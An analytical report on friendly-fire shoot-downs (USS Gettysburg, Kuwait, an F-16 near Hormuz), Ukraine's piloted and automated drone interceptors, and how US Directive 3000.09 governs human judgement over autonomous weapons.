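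People outside the ship noticed the mistake almost at once. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

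### Faulty equipment or a bad decision

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shoot-down.

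The equipment was nevertheless in poor condition. The War Zone quotes sailors describing several intermittent IFF faults. Replies on the screen could be out of date, the newest military mode sometimes did not appear, and the system did not always match replies with the tracks the ships shared. Nobody had reported these problems properly, and The Washington Times (2025) says the new watch did not know about the malfunction that night, though they should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly.

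An unreported fault makes a missing reply look like stronger evidence of an enemy than it is. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the Canadian rifle experiments, where participants judged a missing reply sensibly only after being told how reliable the device was.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves this out. It attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not speak up firmly enough. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but lists the IFF malfunction later in the same article. The investigation counts the deficient IFF and data link among the circumstances that made the decision wrong, because the captain could have understood and allowed for them. A senior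 officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

Lack of practice made the faults harder to handle. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The ship's crew took no part in planning the strikes and did not understand when the jets would return or by which route. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

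The Navy has not published its disciplinary decisions, so it is unclear how it judged individuals. The captain left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says that his standard two-year tour had ended.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's statement from the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributes the shoot-downs to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, but does not name the weapon used against the F-15Es.

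A ground-based missile battery was first assumed to have shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. People familiar with the incident then told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) called that account uncorroborated.

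No official finding has replaced these reports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on the statement of 2 March. It also cites a September report by the Pentagon's inspector general, but that report assessed losses in operations between April and June. Valduga (2026) wrote in late September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

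If a fighter pilot did fire, the mistake is hard to understand. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types carry IFF. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air-defence mission first sends an IFF challenge and, if no friendly reply comes back, flies close enough to look. He thought small heat-seeking missiles had hit the F-15Es from behind, since everyone survived. That would suggest a shot from fairly short range, in daylight, at large twin-engined jets that look nothing like a propeller-driven drone. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot sent a challenge, or whether a ground controller had told him the targets were hostile.

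Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before. Three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots say that they bombed an American base in Kuwait in two F-5 fighters, and that the resulting confusion led a Kuwaiti jet to shoot down the F-15Es. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft gives their story some support, and a raid by crewed jets would explain the error better than drones alone. But the men spoke anonymously on the state television of a country at war. They also say that the F-15Es were heading for Iran, whereas Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* reports that the jets were defending Kuwait against Shahed-type drones. If Sandboxx is right, the Kuwaiti and American pilots were doing the same job in the same airspace.

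### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman and survived. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. On 6 December CENTCOM announced a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation is under way.

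CENTCOM's wording does not make clear whether a missile hit the F-16. CENTCOM also did not give the other aircraft's type, or say whether that aircraft had a crew and what part its software played. The case therefore cannot yet count as either human or machine error.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who or what identified the target | Time available | Who could have stopped the shot | Information that did not arrive | Evidence |
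|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH17, 2014 | Launcher crew | Not established | The crew and anyone directing them | Air traffic control's knowledge of the flight | Completed safety investigation and criminal trial |
| PS752, 2020 | Operator, using a radar with a 107° heading error | About 45 s from detection to launch | The operator, or the command centre if it had received his message | The military's own clearance for the flight | Completed Iranian investigation, which Canada disputes in part |
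| Gettysburg, 2024 | Ship's crew, from tracks shown as "unknown" | Enough, according to investigators; about a minute between the two missiles | The captain, the strike group's staff and the admiral | Reliable IFF replies, the jets' return plan, calls to cease fire | Completed Navy investigation, partly blacked out |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Unknown | Reportedly the pilot; any controller's role is unknown | Unknown | Official statement that Kuwaiti forces fired; other details from the press |
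| F-16, 2026 | Another US aircraft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Preliminary official assessment |

People misidentify aircraft even when no machine fires automatically. If the press reports are right, the Kuwaiti case destroyed the most aircraft of any friendly-fire incident in this section and probably involved the least automation, because a pilot fired three times. But these cases can't show that human approval is more dangerous than automatic fire. Crews approve most shots at aircraft, so most mistaken shots will have had human approval even if people catch many errors. There is no published count of the errors that crews caught, as with the Vincennes and Patriot accidents.

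Equipment faults contributed to both of the mistakes that investigators have described in detail, and automatic fire would not have removed those faults. A Tor that fired on its own would have used the same wrong heading, and an Aegis ship in its most automatic setting would have received the same incomplete IFF data. Whether either would have fired depends on its criteria. The Tor might not have fired at PS752 if its software had given enough weight to a steady climb. If the Aegis software had treated any unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier as hostile, the ship might have fired at all three F/A-18s.

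### What a person in the loop could have done

The strongest evidence for keeping a person in the loop comes from the pauses in these engagements. The Tor operator had already stopped to ask for instructions, and the airliner would have been saved if the operator had obeyed the rule not to fire without them. On the Gettysburg, there was about a minute in which an order could have stopped the second missile, and people nearby had already seen the error. A person can use such a pause to consider a radio message or a colleague's doubt, which a firing program cannot take into account unless it was designed to.

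Neither pause helped, for different reasons. In Iran, an operator broke a sound rule that his equipment did not enforce. A lock requiring a code from the command centre would have enforced it, but would also leave the unit unable to fire at a real cruise missile whenever the link failed. In the Red Sea, the staff had the authority and information to stop the engagement but did not act. Joint practice in stopping engagements would address that problem better than another approval button.

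Bode and Watts argue that operators exercise meaningful control only if they understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's output. The Gettysburg's new watch did not know that the IFF was faulty and thought that no friendly jets were still in the air, so they did not meet at least two of these conditions, even though a person decided to fire. The Tor operator did not know about his heading error either. A rule that requires only human approval would have classed both engagements as under human control.

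Some automation could have helped these crews without taking over the decision to fire. Airliners broadcast their positions, so software can compare those positions with a radar's own tracks. A heading error of 107 degrees would make every airliner appear displaced by the same angle, which software could easily detect. A ship's software could likewise warn a new watch that IFF replies have stopped matching tracks. Both functions are far less controversial than automatic fire, although crews would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared too often.

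### Whether shared tracks would have helped

In most of these cases, the missing information did not have to come from an ally. Protecting the airliners required a connection between civil air traffic control and a missile crew, and in Iran both belonged to the same country. The Gettysburg and its jets belonged to the same navy and shared a data link and a network for combining radar data. Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired, but the jets still appeared as "unknown". Connecting more ships to a network does little good if the software fails to attach a friendly reply to the right track, or if the crew can't tell when it has failed.

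The Kuwaiti case is the most relevant to sharing tracks because it is the only one that involved two allies, but it is also the hardest to draw lessons from. If American controllers had the F-15Es on their screens and the Kuwaiti pilot or his controller did not, a shared air picture might have prevented the loss of three aircraft. If the pilot already had the tracks, or fired without checking IFF, the remedy is to change training and firing procedures. No one can tell which explanation is right unless the investigators publish what was on the Kuwaiti displays.

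## Interception in Ukraine: what machines do and what operators still decide

Ukraine has more combat experience with counter-drone defence than any other country. Interceptor drones alone destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to a count by General Oleksandr Syrskyi cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The evidence on Ukraine's thousands of interceptions consists mostly of official totals, manufacturers' descriptions and what crews have told journalists, whereas accident investigators have reconstructed a handful of mistaken engagements almost second by second.

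### How crews receive their targets

Ukraine's air picture starts with radars that measure an object's height as well as its direction and distance. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) explains that these radars detect drones tens of kilometres away and also track the Ukrainian interceptor, so a crew can see both aircraft. Each interceptor crew works in an assigned zone and gets its tracks from one fixed radar. Data from dozens of radars also go to situation centres, where representatives of different units coordinate the crews and choose which weapons to use.

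Radars miss drones that fly low behind trees and hills. Serhii, call sign "Varshava", who commands an interceptor company in the Darknode battalion, told Ukrainska Pravda that some Shaheds now fly at 100 metres and can be almost overhead without appearing on radar. He wants mobile gun teams posted along the hidden stretches of the route, where people can see or hear the drones that radar misses.

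Microphones do the same job over a larger area. The Ukrainian group Sky Fortress has deployed more than 10,000 acoustic sensors, according to Großwald's *U.S. Deploys Ukrainian "Sky Map" Counter-Drone Command-and-Control Platform*. Janes describes each sensor as a flat box about 30 cm square, containing an Android phone that connects through the mobile network. NATO official Tom Goffus said acoustic sensors cover the whole country up to 1,000 metres and cost less than €50 million, according to Euromaidan Press's *"It's crazy!" NATO marvels at Ukraine's cheap acoustic sensor system*. But Kyryl Liukov, who heads drone work at a charity that equips interceptor crews, wants many more sensors on towers and tall buildings, which suggests the coverage has gaps.

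Several software systems carry this information. The Sky Fortress sensors feed Virazh, the national command and control network for air defence. Sky Map, which the same group developed, merges radar, acoustic and camera data on one display. Delta is a shared digital map of the whole war. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Delta to volunteers who began work in 2016. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the armed forces officially adopted it in August 2024.

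In March 2026 the ministry added a radar tool to Delta's phone app, which is available to everyone in the armed forces. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Launches Out DELTA Mobile Feature Showing Air Threat Movement* that the tool shows hostile aircraft moving on a map and alerts the user when one comes within a chosen radius. The alert warns soldiers of the threat, but the situation centres still decide which weapon to use against it.

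The American general James Hecker said that mobile gun teams learn in six hours to read a tablet showing where drones are heading, according to Militarnyi's *US General discussed the work of the Ukrainian acoustic drone detection system*. In his example, a favourable case from earlier in the war, the sensors tracked 84 drones and the gun teams shot down 80. Russia later sent Shaheds above 500 metres, where machine guns are less effective, and by March 2026 the gun teams were shooting down only a small share of the targets.

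A jammer needs less precise information than a gun because it can disrupt satellite navigation or radio links across an area, but jamming is easier to resist. Eugene Lesin, a deputy company commander in Darknode, says in Kyiv Post's *Interview With Darknode UAV Interceptor* that Russia has fitted Shaheds with equipment that counters Ukrainian jamming.

### A piloted interception

Ukrainian crews mainly use small fixed-wing interceptors against reconnaissance drones and multicopters against Shaheds. A fixed-wing interceptor takes about 15 minutes to prepare and reaches 160–180 km/h, but some can fly for more than an hour. A multicopter can take off within a minute of being placed on its launch pad and fly at 350 or even 400 km/h, but its battery soon runs out. The crew consists of a pilot, a navigator who follows the target on radar, a technician, and often an engineer who fits the warhead.

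The crew picks a position near the target's expected route and waits, sometimes for hours. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), a pilot named Oleh says his crew assembles the drone and arms it when the target crosses a certain line. After take-off, he has about ten minutes to complete the interception. The crew's position limits which targets it can attack. In Vibe 107.6's *Meet the underground squad with the lives of countless civilians*, a crew watches a Shahed fly towards the city of Izyum, 18 km away, and cannot intercept it.

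When another Shahed comes within reach, the same crew launches a Sting, a Ukrainian multicopter. Their radar shows only roughly where the Shahed is. One of them reads out the heights, 360 metres for the target and 700 for the interceptor, while the team searches the thermal image for the white spot of the Shahed's engine.

Two American soldiers who trained on another interceptor, the P1-SUN, describe the navigator as essential and ideally more experienced than the pilot. Bower and Martire (2026) write in *Interceptor Training and Employment* that the navigator manages the route and timing and talks the pilot onto the target. Nearly half of the class failed the flying test for admission.

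On the final approach, the pilot flies beside the Shahed or slightly ahead of it and sets off the charge near the warhead in the Shahed's nose. A Shahed only knocked off course may explode on the ground. Many interceptors explode only on command, so the pilot can break off at the last moment. One unit flew the same fixed-wing interceptor 50 times without finding a target and landed it each time. After an explosion, the crew waits for the radar to confirm the result, which took several minutes in one interception that Euromaidan Press describes.

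Piloted interceptions fail for many reasons. Some Shaheds carry a rear-facing camera and swerve when it detects an interceptor. A fixed-wing interceptor can stall if it turns too sharply to follow an evading target. Crews near the front often have to move their radars, and the radars' coverage then overlaps and causes interference. Bower and Martire add that only about six to eight drones can operate in one area before their radio signals seriously interfere with each other, so training more pilots is not enough by itself to let more interceptors fly.

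### Automatic terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over flying in the last part of the chase. One drone already in service with it is the LITAVR, a multicopter made by F-Drones. Its software highlights a possible target at up to 2 km, depending on the weather, according to 24 Канал's *Defender Media показали відео, як працює система донаведення на дронах-перехоплювачах LITAVR* (2026). Once the target is visually confirmed, the operator presses a button marked "Intercept" and the drone flies towards it. The operator can still control the throttle and detonate the charge. F-Drones has fitted the guidance to every LITAVR built since March 2026 without raising the price of 83,000 hryvnias, about $1,900.

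On SkyFall's P1-SUN Long interceptor, the software and the pilot divide the work in a similar way. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) reposts a New York Times report on a test against a replica Shahed. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until he could make out its shape, ordered the interceptor to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button for the final attack.

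The detection range and the direction of approach determine how much time the operator has to check the target visually. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h closes on a Shahed flying away from it at 185 km/h by 32 metres a second, so it needs about a minute to cover the last 2 km. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives the P1-SUN Long's detection range as up to 800 metres, which would leave 25 seconds at these speeds. Against a jet-powered drone approaching head-on at 400 km/h, 2 km would leave 10 seconds and 800 metres only 4. The operator can make a considered visual check in the slow chase, but hardly in the head-on approach.

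Terminal guidance accounted for a small part of Ukraine's interceptions in the first half of 2026. SkyFall told the Times in June that AI had helped its interceptors hit "dozens" of Shaheds since the previous November, out of "thousands" of interceptions. Even if "dozens" meant 90 and "thousands" only 2,000, the share would be less than 5%.

It also leaves the earlier part of the flight to the pilot. A sergeant with the call sign "Pegasus", from another Ukrainian anti-drone unit, told Defender Media that the harder problem is getting the interceptor into position for the guidance to work. Companies have started to automate this too. According to LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026), WIY Drones has built a system that launches an interceptor, flies it to an assigned sector without GPS, and recognises and tracks the target. The pilot still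 confirms the target and detonates the warhead manually. The company has tested automatic detonation internally and is still refining it.

### The system tested near Kharkiv

MaXon Systems built the interceptor that Ukrainian officials describe as 95% automated. The company takes part in Brave1, a state programme that helps Ukrainian defence companies with grants, testing and contacts in the armed forces. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) relays an interview in which MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, explained how the interceptor works.

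The operator presses one button to launch the interceptor, a small fixed-wing drone with a 1 kg warhead. It climbs to a preset height and waits for a target. It can stay in the air for up to 70 minutes. The operator watches a display fed by radar, selects a target and presses "Start". The interceptor then flies to the target on autopilot, navigating by ground beacons and its own sensors instead of GPS. The operator can set the speed and the method of approach. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch company takes over, finds the Shahed and guides the interceptor to it.

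In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov used "one click" to describe the attack, which starts with the second of Solntsev's two button presses. Launching before choosing a target also means that preparation and climbing don't use up the time available to decide.

The Ukrainian military's 12th Special Purpose Center tested the system in combat in Kharkiv Oblast. DroneXL (2026) dates the first confirmed combat interceptions to 8 June, but according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*, Brave1 had reported on the system on 22 May, and the system had already passed its combat trials. DroneXL may have mistaken the date of Fedorov's announcement, also 8 June, for the date of the interceptions.

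MaXon reports several confirmed kills, but neither the company nor the ministry has published the number of launches, misses or cancelled attacks, so the success rate is not publicly known. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* notes that there is no public independent evaluation of the system's accuracy. The test does show that an automated interceptor can find and destroy a Shahed in combat.

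### What the 95% measures

The 95% figure has at least two meanings. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* uses it for the automated share of the interception cycle, which runs from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed. It does not explain whether this is a share of time, of steps or of the pilot's workload. If it is a share of time, a ten-minute interception with 30 seconds of human work would be 95% automated, even if the whole decision to attack fell within those 30 seconds.

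The ministry's cycle also starts at launch, so it leaves out the detection and tracking that put the target on the operator's screen, although machines do much of this work. It also leaves out whatever people did to establish that the track was Russian.

Defence Blog gives the result of the Kharkiv test, which Brave1 confirmed, as "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions" with minor manual corrections by pilots. Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny* takes this to mean that the whole process ran automatically in 95% of cases. Exactly 95% would require at least 20 interceptions, 19 of them without correction. That would be a lot for a system with "several" confirmed kills, unless the company also counted failed attempts.

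Neither meaning is a success rate, since a system could run automatically in 95% of its flights and miss in most of them. The number is easy to misread because other reports do use 95% for success. DroneXL, for example, reports a 95% hit rate for Merops, an American interceptor that a pilot first guides to within sight of the target.

### What the operator can check and cancel

MaXon's interceptor attacks nothing until the operator presses "Start", so the system has a human in the loop up to that point. Accounts of how the operator selects a target mention a radar display but no camera image. The operator can therefore check a track's position, height, speed and route, and ask a situation centre about it, but apparently can't see the aircraft before ordering the attack. The pilot of a LITAVR or a P1-SUN sees the target before giving the equivalent order.

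After that, the operator is on the loop. Brave1 says the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. An interceptor flying at 250 km/h towards a Shahed 20 km away, which is approaching at 185 km/h, needs nearly three minutes to meet it. That is long enough for a colleague who knows the track is friendly to report it. Cancelling also requires a working radio link, and no published description explains what the interceptor does if jamming cuts the link.

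The recognition software may provide a second check, because it uses the interceptor's own camera and so does not simply repeat an error in the radar data. If an operator selected a helicopter by mistake, software that accepts only Shahed-shaped objects should find nothing to attack. Solntsev says the interceptor can break off and pursue another target. However, MaXon has not published how often its software mistakes other aircraft for Shaheds.

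Identification is easier in Ukraine than in many other places because the country closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022. A propeller-driven object arriving from Russia in a group of fifty is almost certainly hostile. Ukraine's own drones are a bigger problem. Bower and Martire call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge, especially where several units' defences overlap. They do not say how many friendly drones interceptors have destroyed, and official interception statistics cover only Russian drones. The rate of mistaken interceptions, which would be the best evidence of whether operators catch errors, is therefore unknown.

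### Weather and cost

Some people who know these interceptors well doubt that automation should come first. Bower and Martire, writing in April 2026, called push-button interception "currently economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and computers, and AI models that are sensitive to their surroundings. The Kharkiv test has partly met this objection. The interceptor costs about $3,500, compared with an estimated $40,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed. However, that price excludes the radar network the interceptor depends on, which a country without one would have to build.

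Varshava's objection concerns the weather, which affects every drone. He first wants many more piloted crews covering the likely routes, and then an interceptor that works in all weather, even if a pilot still flies it. Solntsev argues that automation reduces the problem because the interceptor no longer depends on what a pilot can see. He may be right about the flight to the target, which needs only radar data and navigation. But in the last kilometre, cloud or rain can block a camera whether a person or a program is using it, and the LITAVR's detection range already varies with the weather. Separate success rates for nights with clear and bad weather would settle much of this dispute, but neither side has published any.

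The shortage of pilots is a stronger argument for automation. According to the Times report that Low reposts, training enough pilots is a bigger challenge than building interceptors. A crew that flies by camera can attack only one target at a time, but MaXon says that one crew can manage several of its interceptors. It also plans to let one operator control launch stations tens or hundreds of kilometres away. Litnarovych reports in *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate* that a pilot, call sign "Hulk", has already shot down two Shaheds from 500 km away. Remote control keeps pilots out of danger, but they still need automation to handle more targets.

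### Interception rates in 2026

Interceptor drones destroyed about a third of the Russian drones that Ukraine shot down in February 2026, according to air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat in UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors destroy every third enemy drone*. Most of these interceptors had a pilot. Russia then turned increasingly to jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch.

The figures for jet-powered drones come from two Kyiv Independent articles, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) and *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, and from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

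| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Slower types stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | About 55% of 2,730 | Not given | President Volodymyr Zelensky |
| About August to October | Nearly 60% of Geran-4s, up to 80% in some attacks | Not given | General Staff |
| 22–28 November | 871 of 1,126 (77%) | 91% | General Staff |
| Statement of 6 December | At least 80% | 95–100%, depending on the weather | Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi |

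The interception rate for jet-powered drones has clearly risen, but the number getting through has fallen much less. In September, about 1,230 of 2,730 jet-powered drones (45%) were not stopped. In the last full week of November, 255 were not stopped, equivalent to about 1,090 in 30 days. Russia was launching them about 77% faster by then, which cancelled out most of the improvement.

The overall rate is even less informative because it depends on the mix of drones. Ukraine stopped 83% of all drones in the November week, when nearly 60% were jet-powered. If 20% had been jet-powered and the rates for each type had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 88%.

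### Why these rates do not measure autonomy

Ukraine's official interception counts combine the work of fighter aircraft, missile units, jammers, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones. They also include decoys and drones that jamming "neutralised". None of the published rates separates piloted interceptors from automated ones.

Piloted F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys, according to Drapatyi. If that share applied in the week of 22–28 November, F-16s stopped about 31% of the jet-powered drones launched, and other defences stopped 46%. Drapatyi also said Ukraine has problems obtaining air-to-air missiles for its fighters. The interception rate could therefore rise or fall with the missile supply, even if Ukraine's use of autonomy stayed the same.

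The automated system tested near Kharkiv can't have caused the improvement against jets unless MaXon has since made it much faster. In June, its top speed was 300 km/h, which it could hold for only a few minutes. Jet-powered Gerans fly at 400 km/h or more, and MaXon was planning an upgrade at the time to counter them.

Faster interceptors have probably contributed. SkyFall built the JetKiller by modifying the P1-SUN's propulsion. A company spokesperson told Janes in July that the Gerans can't fly at top speed for long without running out of fuel. The JetKiller strikes once they slow down. The General Staff has said that new interceptors under test have shot down dozens of jet-powered drones, but it didn't say how much of each flight was automatic.

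Outside analysts have little evidence about Ukraine's interceptions. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not disclosed how it improved its results, and suggests a reorganisation of its interceptor-drone defences as the most likely cause. It relies on a single day's figures, 56 of 74 jet-powered drones stopped on 3 November, which the air force published while some drones were still in the air. Defence24 is also sceptical of Russian claims, including a video that supposedly shows one reconnaissance drone evading 16 interceptors. The video appears to combine recordings of several drones, and many clips end just as the interceptor arrives.

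To measure the effect of autonomy, Ukraine would have to compare piloted and automated interceptors against the same type of drone, in similar weather and with the same radar coverage. For each kind of interceptor, it would have to record launches as well as kills, the operator's working time, and any friendly drones hit. A buyer would learn more from even a small trial of this kind than from the national interception rate. Commanders could run one by using the two kinds on alternate nights in the same sector.

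### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that under a mass attack a person may authorize fire without making a real decision. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction because exhausted people approve recommendations they can no longer evaluate. Its main example concerns targets for Ukrainian attacks, not incoming drones. Ukraine's Avengers program, which works with Delta, identifies up to 12,000 Russian targets a week in video from drones and other cameras.

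Ukrainian officials reply that Avengers filters information for people and does not replace their judgement, according to the same article. The volume alone does not refute this, because 12,000 targets a week averages one every 50 seconds, which a few analysts working in shifts could look at. The officials' reply is less convincing for peak times, and it does not show how often analysts reject the program's proposals.

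SkyFall's managers and Ukrainian commanders told the Times that a person must confirm each kill by an interceptor drone. The newspaper judged that this limit is now clearly ethical and no longer technical. In July, F-Drones claimed that its fully autonomous interceptor had hit its target in a field trial (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Українська F-Drones розробила перший в світі автономний дрон-перехоплювач*, 2026). SkyFall is also testing automatic launch after a radar detection. DroneXL (2026) notes that nobody has said on the record what will happen to the remaining human steps when hundreds of Shaheds arrive faster than operators can authorise attacks on them.

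Manual piloting currently slows approval. A pilot who spends ten minutes on each interception can attack at most six targets an hour, and sees each one through a camera before the interception ends. An operator who only selects tracks could approve 180 an hour at 20 seconds each, the pace assumed in the earlier decision-time example. The critics' argument therefore applies only weakly to most of the interceptions Ukraine has carried out so far, but much more strongly to MaXon's plan for one operator with many launchers.

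The Cipher Brief argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance, and it describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to work this way. The argument is plausible where almost everything in the sky is an attacking drone, because a wrong interception would usually destroy a cheap unmanned aircraft, while a missed Shahed can kill people in their homes. It is weaker near the front, where Ukrainian drones share the airspace, and wherever helicopters and fighters pursue the same targets. The article gives no casualty figures for either approach.

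It also proposes treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. In Ukraine this would produce many false alarms, because on a night with 500 Shaheds an attentive operator should approve nearly everything. Exercises with a few planted false tracks, such as a returning Ukrainian drone among simulated Shaheds, would better test whether operators still look before they press "Start".

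## Official rules on human judgement and authority to fire

Ukrainian commanders say that a person must confirm every kill by an interceptor drone. Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, contains no such requirement. It permits weapons that select their own targets, and it exempts many supervised air defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Even so, a Defense Department official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

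### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and the latest public version in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive sets requirements rather than prohibiting any particular weapon system.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify objects, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive calls such a system operator-supervised if its design lets an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage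 occurs, which corresponds to a human on the loop.

Designers of both kinds must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that the phrase is deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A commander could therefore meet the requirement by approving each shot, or by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun.

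The requirements around the phrase are more concrete. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. In Hawley's account of the lost F/A-18, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" did not realise that the system would then fire. If that is right, a display that made this clear could have saved the pilot.

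The directive also allows some risk of mistakes. Under its rules, developers should reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the design, test plans or results, risks to anyone who is not a target, and the legal review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

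### Which counter-drone weapons escape the senior review

The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that choose and attack "materiel targets" for "local defense" if the attack is "time-critical" or threatens to saturate the defences. The system must be defending a fixed installation with personnel present or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with people on board. It may be networked and located some distance from what it protects. A separate clause extends the exemption to systems defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

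The table applies the text to common counter-drone weapons. The answers are inferences from the text's wording, because the department has not published rulings on these cases.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun at a staffed base that fires only at targets an operator selects | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun at the same base with a supervised automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, against time-critical or saturation attacks |
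| Automatic gun that nobody can stop | Autonomous | Yes |
| Automatic jammer | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Interceptor drone sent after a track that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor drone that patrols near a staffed base and picks its own targets under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| The same drone, built to continue an attack after losing its radio link | Autonomous, and doubtful as operator-supervised | Probably |
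| The same drone, protecting soldiers on foot in open country | Autonomous | Probably |

An automatic gun at a base is close to the case the exemption describes. It stands in one place, its shells reach only a few kilometres, and an operator can switch it off. But if the gun has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, the department must treat it as autonomous even if its crews always approve each target, because only a weapon with no autonomous mode counts as semi-autonomous. A gun guarding an unstaffed depot would not qualify as defending an installation with personnel.

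Under the American definitions, whether an interceptor drone is semi-autonomous depends on what the operator selects. MaXon's interceptor, which attacks a track after the operator presses "Start", would be semi-autonomous because the definitions expressly allow software to guide the final approach. If it switched to another target, it would remain semi-autonomous only if the operator chose that target.

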